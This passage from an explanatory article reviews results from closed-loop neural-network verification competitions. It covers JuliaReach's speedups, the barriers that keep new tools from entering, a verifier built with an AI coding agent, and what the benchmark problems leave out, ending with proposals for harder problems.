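In 2026, JuliaReach's verification time fell from 232 to 66 seconds for the ReLU version of TORA and from 40 to 14 minutes for the double pendulum. Changes to the Julia language had slowed its Taylor model libraries, and these gains followed a rewrite of those libraries. JuliaReach became slower on a few problems, including the robust navigation controller, where its time rose from 5.2 to 7.6 seconds.

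This doesn't necessarily mean the field has stalled. With 21 of 23 questions settled, the competition has little room left to show progress, and it can't show whether a tool can now handle a larger plant or network. It also covers only the tools that enter, and neither CLIPPER nor DiffReach did. DiffReach has computed reachable sets for a 72-variable group of quadrotors.

Entering a closed-loop verification tool in ARCH-COMP takes more work than entering a single-network tool in VNN-COMP. VNN-COMP has standard file formats for networks and specifications, while ARCH-COMP describes its specifications in plain text and its plants in formats such as MATLAB functions. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that a common format would make it easier for new tools to join.

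Writing a competitive tool may also be getting easier. Two Stony Brook University researchers built Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in VNN-COMP 2026, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN. No comparable tool has yet entered the closed-loop competition.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The 12 problems also leave out much of what makes real controllers hard to verify. All the controllers are feedforward networks, with no memory of earlier inputs, and they read the plant's state exactly. None uses a camera, although the taxiing and braking studies show how much computation image-based control requires. The unicycle is the only plant with a continuous disturbance, an error of at most 0.0001 in its acceleration.

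Every specification also ends at a fixed time, at most 40 seconds after the start. Verifying a controller that runs for hours would need an invariant set or a certificate, which the competition doesn't require.

Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks, richer plant dynamics and more demanding specifications. The results also suggest adding problems with 100 or 200 control steps and, for each plant, a series of increasingly wide starting sets. Each tool would then have a measurable limit instead of a single pass or fail.
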